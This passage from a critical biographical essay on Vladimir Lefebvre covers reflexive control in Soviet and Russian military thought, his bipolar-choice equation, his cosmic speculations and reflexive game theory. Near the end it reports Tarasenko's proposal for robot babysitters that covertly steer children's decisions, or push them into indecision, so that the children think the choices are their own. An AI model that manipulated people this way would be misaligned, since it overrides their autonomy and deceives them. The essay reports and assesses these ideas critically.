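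Chotikul drew on Lefebvre's ethical theory for much of her explanation of why Americans were vulnerable. Game theorists assume "external symmetry" when they treat two players as alike in every respect the model leaves out, and she thought Americans made the same assumption about the Soviet Union. She quoted Lefebvre's view that propaganda works best when it hides its influence, for instance by telling Americans that both societies have red tape and both want peace. Anyone who interpreted Soviet declarations of goodwill by the rules of the first ethical system would then misjudge them.

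Chotikul's argument shares a weakness with much of this literature. If reflexive control covers any successful attempt to shape an opponent's decision, examples can be found throughout every country's history, not only Russia's. She also drew on much more speculative ideas about national character, including a theory that traced Russian national character to the custom of swaddling infants.

### Did the Soviet or Russian military use it?

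The best evidence that reflexive control had entered Russian military thought comes from officers' own publications. Thomas's 2004 article draws on Russian military authors, including Major General M. D. Ionov, who wrote in the 1990s about reflexive control of an enemy in combat. Thomas also describes Soviet parades of dummy missiles, intended to mislead Western observers about the nuclear balance. The parades are a good example of reflexive control, but armies staged deceptions long before Lefebvre, and such deceptions don't require his mathematics.

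Katri Pynnöniemi and Minna Jokela (2020) noticed that Russian authors debating "hybrid war", the mixing of military force with subversion and propaganda, do not mention Lefebvre's theory, although they describe very similar methods. They suggested that the debate might itself be a form of strategic deception. Saíz Lasheras (2025), in *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, rejects this. He argues that Russian researchers discuss reflexive control in the fields where one would expect it, game theory and the theory of control systems, and that some Russian critics find it too abstract for military use. He also cites the historian Raymond Garthoff's point that the Soviet Union could not risk misleading its own officers merely to mislead foreigners.

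This explanation of the gap is more convincing, because the alternative treats missing evidence as a sign of deception. But Saíz Lasheras goes too far when he presents reflexive control as little more than a theoretical model resembling game theory, since Ionov and other soldiers wrote about it for a military readership.

Saíz Lasheras also quotes a study for Canada's defence research agency by Keir Giles and colleagues (2018), who took the concept seriously but advised against most uses of it by Canadian forces. They found that it requires many coordinated efforts over a long period and is fairly easy to counter once the target knows about it. They also warned that unrelated activities can look like parts of one plan, which leads observers to overestimate Russian success. The published record therefore supports only the conclusion that Russian officers studied and recommended reflexive control.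 Showing that they used Lefebvre's theory in an operation would require evidence such as a planning document or a participant's account.

The mathematician Jonathan Farley, who has worked on national security problems, has described Lefebvre's theory as a Soviet alternative to the game theory that the American defence establishment had adopted. The description is fair about the theory's origins, since Lefebvre wanted to describe what game theory left out. But it would be misleading to infer that each superpower had its own theory of conflict. Soviet researchers, including Germeier, also worked on game theory, and articles by interested officers do not show that reflexive control had a comparable standing in Soviet defence planning.

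### The claim about superpower negotiations

Umpleby also writes that people at the highest levels of both governments used the ethical theory to prevent misunderstandings during the collapse of the Soviet Union, and that nobody used it this way during the break-up of Yugoslavia. He does not say who used it, in which talks, or how he knows.

Umpleby met Lefebvre at a cybernetics conference in the early 1980s and invited him to join the American side in a series of discussions with Soviet scientists. Lefebvre warned him that this would cause a problem. While trying to resolve it, Umpleby learned how Soviet officials negotiated. He concluded that in the first ethical system, the two sides look for points they can agree on. In the second, each side issues ultimatums about what it will not accept, and whatever neither has ruled out becomes the agreement, so neither side has to admit to a compromise.

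This is first-hand evidence only about scientific exchanges. Umpleby interprets his diplomatic examples, such as Kennedy's difficult meeting with Khrushchev in 1961, through the theory in hindsight. He is also unreliable on some details of Lefebvre's career. For example, he places Lefebvre at Moscow's Institute for Systems Studies, which opened in 1976, two years after Lefebvre left the Soviet Union.

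Someone in either government may well have read Lefebvre or heard him speak, given his contacts with defence analysts. By the end of the Soviet period, Umpleby was arguing that the theory had practical value. *Publications by Stuart A. Umpleby* lists a 1991 article on theories that could guide the reform of socialist societies, part of which appeared separately as a piece on negotiating procedures and ethical convictions in the two countries. But Umpleby's claim that the theory influenced talks between the governments remains unproven without a named negotiator or a document.

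## Models of choice, cosmology and renewed work with Russia, 1985 to 2020

*Algebra of Conscience* allowed only two values, good and evil. This made it hard to test, because people who face the same choice repeatedly seldom choose the same way every time. From the mid-1980s Lefebvre worked on a version that gives the probability of each choice. It describes bipolar choice, in which the chooser treats one of two alternatives as positive and the other as negative. Examples include choosing whether to tell the truth or lie, and whether to call an acquaintance strong or weak.

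### The equation for bipolar choice

Lefebvre published the central equation in 1991 and 1992:

X₁ = x₁ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)x₃

All the quantities lie between 0 and 1. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber, in *Functions of Fast Reflexion in Bipolar Choice*, define them as follows:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X₁ | Readiness: the probability with which the person is prepared to choose the positive pole |
| x₁ | The world's pressure towards the positive pole at the moment of choice |
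| x₂ | The pressure towards the positive pole that the person expects from experience |
| x₃ | Intention: how strongly the person wants to choose the positive pole |

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1/2, readiness is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. So a person whose circumstances, expectations and wishes are evenly balanced still leans towards the positive pole. The lean is never towards the negative pole, because the equation can only add to the present pressure.

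As the expected pressure x₂ increases, the intention has less effect on the choice. Lefebvre explained this through conscience. Suppose a man finds a wallet and means to return it (x₃ = 1), but everything around him presses him to keep it (x₁ = 0). If he expected the world to encourage honesty (x₂ = 1), the equation gives 0, and he keeps the wallet. If he expected temptation (x₂ = 0), it gives 1, and he returns it.

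The difference comes from the man's self-image, which Lefebvre calculated as X₂ = 1 − x₃ + x₂x₃. When the man expects encouragement, his self-image is 1, so he sees himself as honest and feels no guilt that would stop him from keeping the wallet. When he expects temptation, his self-image is 0. He sees himself about to keep the wallet, feels guilty and stops.

The formula for the self-image extends the awareness rule of *Algebra of Conscience* to values between 0 and 1, and the full equation applies that rule twice. Lefebvre proved that no other rule, applied twice in this way, produces the equation, so he interpreted the equation's inner part as the person's image of himself. The theorem cannot show that people have such images, because it is only about a formula.

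If either pressure equals 1, intention drops out of the equation, and Lefebvre called such a choice automatic. If both are 0, readiness equals intention. He identified this case with freedom in his interview with Petrovsky, saying that people are free, and so responsible, when they know the world is pushing them towards the bad alternative.

Lefebvre and Adams-Webber saw automatic choice in a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley. Participants tried to sense another person's answers to easy questions through slight movements of that person's fingers. The other person could not hear the questions, yet the participants answered 87% correctly. With both pressures at 1, the equation gives 100%. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber also argued that bored survey respondents sometimes give wrong answers on purpose because lying has become their positive pole. The model can accommodate either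 behaviour if a theorist may swap the poles afterwards.

They attributed all this to an inborn "processor" that builds images of oneself and others automatically, in one or two milliseconds. That speed is hard to believe, since a single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond.

### When intention matches readiness

Where intention depends only on the two pressures, Lefebvre assumed that it equals readiness, which he called having a correct model of oneself. Replacing x₃ with X₁ and solving gives:

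X₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)

In the 2013 interview he applied this to perception. x₁ is the strength of a stimulus, x₂ is the average strength of earlier ones, and X₁ is the person's estimate. With x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, so a medium stimulus after a run of weak ones would seem very strong.

People overestimate in this direction, but Lefebvre gave no measurements to support the figure of 0.91. The formula also gives an odd result at the extreme. If x₂ is 0, the estimate is 1 for any stimulus, so the faintest sound after complete silence would seem as loud as possible.

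### The golden section

In the early 1970s Adams-Webber and John Benjafield asked people to describe their acquaintances with pairs of opposite adjectives. On average, people chose the positive adjective 62% of the time. In 1976 the two psychologists suggested that the true value was the golden section, about 0.618, which divides a line so that the shorter part is to the longer as the longer is to the whole.

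Lefebvre offered a derivation in 1985. In the later notation, a judge who has no firm test for strength or weakness feels equal pressure both ways, so x₁ = 1/2. Lefebvre further assumed that the judge expects a pressure equal to his own readiness and has a correct model of himself, so x₂ and x₃ both equal X₁. The equation becomes:

X₁ = 1/2 + 1/2(1 − X₁)X₁

Multiplying by 2 and collecting terms gives X₁² + X₁ − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or 0.618.

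The derivation is neat, but the evidence cannot distinguish it from alternatives. Setting all three values to 1/2 gives 0.625, only 0.007 more than the golden section. An experimenter would need nearly 19,000 independent judgements to reduce the margin of error to that difference.

### Predictions and fits

The model fits the adjective results but did not predict them, since they came first. Lefebvre later looked for the same number in experiments on familiarity. Participants saw a shape for one to three milliseconds, too briefly to remember it, and later chose between it and a new one. He treated the old shape as the positive pole. In nine published results, participants chose the old shape 60% to 66% of the time, with an average of 62%.

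Seven of the nine results appeared after Lefebvre's 1985 paper, and the experimenters were not testing his theory, so they had no reason to bias their results towards his number. But he did not publish his analysis until 1995, when he could already see the results, and he decided which studies qualified and which shape counted as positive.

Deciding which pole is positive can take ingenuity. Lefebvre told Petrovsky of a finding by Adams-Webber and Benjafield that a favourable adjective is not always the positive pole. "Strong" can be the positive pole for a bear, but "gentle" cannot, because gentleness is not typical of bears. For a defective watch, the positive pole on the scale from failure to success is "failure". Lefebvre conceded that the model does not explain how alternatives acquire their poles, and left that question to experimental psychologists.

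The best evidence that the model made a real prediction comes from people who begin with a fixed intention. If x₁ is 1/2 and x₂ equals X₁, the equation reduces to X₁ = (1 + x₃)/(2 + x₃). People determined to judge favourably (x₃ = 1) should choose the positive adjective 2/3 of the time, and those determined to judge unfavourably (x₃ = 0) half the time. Adams-Webber reported 0.67 and 0.5. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber cite two studies for these figures, from 1983 and 1997, and only the later one came after the equation was published. The result is a success for the model, though the experimenter was Lefebvre's collaborator and may have known roughly what to expect from the earlier study.

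In *The Law of Self-Reflexion*, Lefebvre (2002) applied his model to puzzles from other researchers' work. E. C. Poulton and Simmonds had asked people to judge the lightness of a grey midway between two samples. The judges avoided the obvious answer, 0.5, and their answers formed two clusters. The model can account for this if most people treat white as positive and the rest treat black as positive. Someone using the golden section would then place the grey at about 0.62 or 0.38 on the scale towards white. This too is a fit to existing data, and the model does not explain why one person would favour white and another black.

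The same paper applied the model to animals choosing between two sources of food. Richard Herrnstein had shown in 1961 that a pigeon's share of pecks at a key tends to match the share of food the key delivers. The formula for a correct self-model can produce something similar, because it rearranges to:

X₁/(1 − X₁) = (1/x₂) × x₁/(1 − x₁)

If x₁ is the positive key's share of the food, the ratio of choices in the model equals the ratio of rewards multiplied by a constant that favours the positive key. William Baum later found that animals usually respond to differences in reward somewhat less strongly than exact matching requires, which the model does not reproduce if x₂ is fixed.

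Lefebvre then worked with the experimental psychologist Federico Sanabria on data from pigeons and rats. Lefebvre told Petrovsky that later experiments had refuted every specific version of most researchers' assumption that the animals were trying to get as much food as possible. He and Sanabria dropped the assumption and reported that the data agreed well with bipolar choice. In some cases the key that gave less food came out as the positive pole. Lefebvre explained this by analogy with people, who see a good deed as tainted by practical gain and therefore see the less profitable option as purer.

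Because pigeons cannot report which key they consider good, Lefebvre and Sanabria had to infer the poles from the same choices they wanted to explain, which makes it easier for the model to fit the data well. Even so, Lefebvre said that American behaviourists, who study behaviour without referring to inner experience, had accepted his approach more readily than anyone else.

### From heat engines to minds in space

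Lefebvre next asked whether the model was connected to the laws of physics. He found that its equations also describe a chain of ideal heat engines. Each engine corresponds to one of a person's successive self-images, and the work it does corresponds to an inner experience. Under certain conditions the chain generates 18 fractions. Fourteen of them match the musical intervals that Hermann von Helmholtz had listed as harmonious in 1885, and the remaining four match other known consonances.

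Helmholtz's list was more than a century old, so this was another fit to existing data. Two things can also obey the same equation without being alike in other ways, as a swing and an electrical circuit do. Lefebvre accepted that no chain of heat engines runs inside anyone's head, and he called the question of what the model then describes "dramatic".

In *The Cosmic Subject*, published in Russian in 1996 and in English in 1997, Lefebvre assumed that the model describes any thinking subject that could exist in the universe, whatever its body. In a passage that Smolyan quotes, he argued that conscience sets beings like us apart, since creatures closer to insects might also have intelligence and technology. The English edition has a foreword by Karl Popper, who died in 1994 and so could have seen at most a draft.

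Lefebvre suggested that such beings might consist of plasma, a gas of charged particles, held in shape by magnetic fields like those around stars and planets. Semenov summarises their purpose as a struggle against the heat death of the universe, the state in which energy has spread so evenly that nothing more can happen. Lefebvre called this struggle the "Big Correction" and used it to explain the activity of quasars and radio galaxies. In *The Algebra of Cosmic Intelligence* Miroshnichenko describes it as a science-fiction narrative. This is a fair description, since the experiments on adjectives and pigeons don't support the idea of minds made of plasma.

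Lefebvre did propose something to look for. Because similar algebra appeared in his models of conscience and of music, he advised astronomers to search for musical structure in signals from space. He pursued this with Yuri Efremov, a Moscow astronomer whom he had met as a schoolboy in the astronomy club of the Moscow Planetarium. Lefebvre and Efremov, in *Cosmic Intelligence and Black Holes*, describe the pattern they wanted, a "double geometrical progression" such as:

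2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24

Lefebvre and a co-author examined measurements of the Rapid Burster, an X-ray source discovered in 1976, that Japanese astronomers had published in 1985. They found a pattern in both the heights of the peaks and the times between them, in which each number was double the one two places earlier, as in 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24. They asked whether intelligent beings were controlling the source, or whether the source was itself a mind.

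The pattern is poor evidence of intelligence, because an ordinary geometric progression also meets the definition. The heights of a ball's bounces and the times between them each shrink by a constant factor, so a bouncing ball would pass the test. Lefebvre and Efremov mention a rival explanation, instability in the disc of matter around the star.

They then proposed that black holes could be minds. In Roy Kerr's mathematical model of a rotating black hole, the interior contains further black holes nested inside one another, which they compared with a person's nested self-images. They suggested that a civilisation might turn itself into one giant personality of this kind and trigger the birth of stars that later collapse into new black holes. They labelled this part of the paper "purely speculative" and gave natural explanations for the galaxies they had singled out. *SETI in Russia, USSR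 and the post-Soviet space* (2019), a history of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has a short section on the work but no mention of any confirmation.

### What has a mind?

Lefebvre returned to the question in *What Is Animacy?* (2013), where he tried to find a place for mind in the world without bringing in a Creator. He drew on Plato's view that ideas exist independently of anyone who thinks them. He argued that the laws of physics leave some bodies with several possible futures, and that an "eidos-navigator", named after Plato's word for an idea or form, selects one of them. He defined a body together with its navigator as animate.

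Petrovsky asked what would then count as inanimate. Lefebvre considered crystals, whose rigid structure seems to leave no uncertainty, but he decided that the heat motion of their molecules creates enough uncertainty for them to count as animate. He concluded that only a body at absolute zero, −273°C, would lack a mind. No physical process can cool a body to that temperature, so under his definition every actual object, including a teacup, is animate.

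Petrovsky nevertheless considered Lefebvre's criterion much stronger than Alan Turing's test, in which a judge compares a machine's answers with a person's. But any computer meets Lefebvre's criterion, even when switched off, whereas a machine can fail Turing's test. Petrovsky also credited Lefebvre with a science of the soul that experiments could refute. An experiment can refute the equation for bipolar choice, but it is hard to see how one could refute the navigator, which by Lefebvre's own account acts through pushes too small for any instrument to detect.

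Lefebvre doubted that every animate body has goals, and he compared his pigeons to the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, whose purposes the researchers never discover. When Petrovsky suggested treating the whole universe as a single subject, Lefebvre welcomed the idea because it removed the need for a separate navigator in every object.

### Return to Russian science

While developing these ideas, Lefebvre was publishing and lecturing in Russia again. The journal *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy) printed one of his articles in 1990, and the Moscow publisher Progress released his book *The Formula of Man* in 1991. Semenov writes that Lefebvre then crossed the Atlantic almost every year.

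In 1994 Lefebvre and Vladimir Lepsky, a former colleague from Moscow, organised a conference on reflexive control at the Institute of Psychology of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Semenov calls it the first of its kind in post-Soviet Russia. Symposia followed every two years, and in 2001 Lepsky became chief editor of a new journal, *Reflexive Processes and Control*, published in Russian and English. Lefebvre joined its editorial board, as did Semenov and Petrovsky. These two are among the main sources on his influence in Russia, and their ties to the journal are a reason to discount some of their praise. The journal and the meetings are still solid evidence that his work had a lasting following there.

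Lefebvre also kept his American defence contacts. In 1999 he presented a sketch of a new theory of group choice at a US Army Research Laboratory workshop. He also worked with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research organisation in Washington. Semenov dates this work to the 2010s, but Lefebvre's biography was on the center's website by 2006. Semenov credits him with a weighty contribution to the fight against terrorism but does not name an operation or a result.

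### Reflexive game theory

Lefebvre set out the full theory in *Lectures on Reflexive Game Theory*, published in Russian in 2009 and in English in 2010. The theory aims to predict each group member's choice from the members' relations and what they urge on one another. It can also be used in reverse, to find what others should urge on someone to obtain a particular choice, which makes it a method of reflexive control.

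Tarasenko (2012), in *Modeling multistage decision processes with Reflexive Game Theory*, illustrates the method with a company choosing a marketing strategy. Three advisers, a, b and d, are allies, and all of them are in conflict with the director, c. The theory writes alliance as a product and conflict as a sum, so the group is abd + c. Lefebvre's awareness rule then turns this expression into an equation for each member. Here it leaves the expression unchanged, so adviser a's equation is:

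a = abd + c

Each letter now stands for a set of actions. A product contains only the actions that all its terms share, and a sum contains every action in any of its terms. If the director urges an action, *a* must include it. Otherwise, *a* may include it only if *b* and *d* both urge it.

Suppose advisers a and b urge an aggressive strategy, their ally d urges a soft one, and the director, their opponent, urges a moderate one. Because b and d disagree, a can choose only the director's moderate strategy. The same is true of b, because a and d disagree. Adviser d hears the aggressive strategy from both allies, so d may choose the moderate strategy alone or combine it with the aggressive one. The director has to include only what all three advisers urge, and they urge nothing in common, so the director can choose freely.

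This result is definite, but it depends on the rule that people must accept whatever an opponent urges. In a real quarrel, they often reject a proposal because of who made it. *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory* (Tarasenko, 2010) explains that Lefebvre also showed that when all the members of a group are allies, or all are in conflict, each chooses the full set of actions whatever the others urge. In this model, three friends who all recommend the same film would have no influence on one another.

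Lefebvre also banned egoism, meaning that members may pursue their own goals, but not at the expense of the group. Tarasenko (2015), in *Socializing Autonomous Units with the Reflexive Game Theory and Resonate-and-Fire neurons*, contrasts this with ordinary game theory, which he describes as built on pure egoism. The contrast is too sharp, because a game theorist can give a player any aims, including the welfare of others. The ban also excludes a problem that game theorists study closely, the member who enjoys a shared benefit and leaves the others to provide it.

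### Robots that persuade

In a 2010 paper, Tarasenko applied the theory to mixed groups of people and robots. In one example, two children, each with a robot babysitter, are deciding whether to race up a tall tree or play with a ball. Each child treats their own robot as an ally and the other pair as rivals. If a and c are the children and b and d are their respective robots, the group is written ab + cd.

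The robots first rule out dangerous actions using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. They then calculate what to urge. If both robots urge playing with the ball, child a's equation allows only the ball game or a rest, whatever the other child urges. If no safe choice exists, the robots try to produce "frustration", a state in which the equation has no solution and the person can't decide.

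Tarasenko preferred this to physical restraint because people would regard the resulting decision as their own. The poisoner in Lefebvre's 1969 essay got the rat to eat in the same way, though the purpose here is to protect. The example is a calculation that was not tested with children, and it assumes the robots know exactly who is allied with whom.

In 2015 Tarasenko extended the theory to robot-only groups, but said it was an open question how to build the theory into robots. He proposed giving each robot its own signal frequency, with one kind of pulse for alliance and another for conflict, and simulated the artificial neurons that would detect the signals.

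Lefebvre and his wife Victorina put his main works online in Russian and English during these years. When Smolyan marked Lefebvre's eightieth birthday in print in 2016, the couple's website held 47 of his scientific articles in English, 28 of which had never appeared in Russian. Lefebvre died on 9 April 2020, aged 83.
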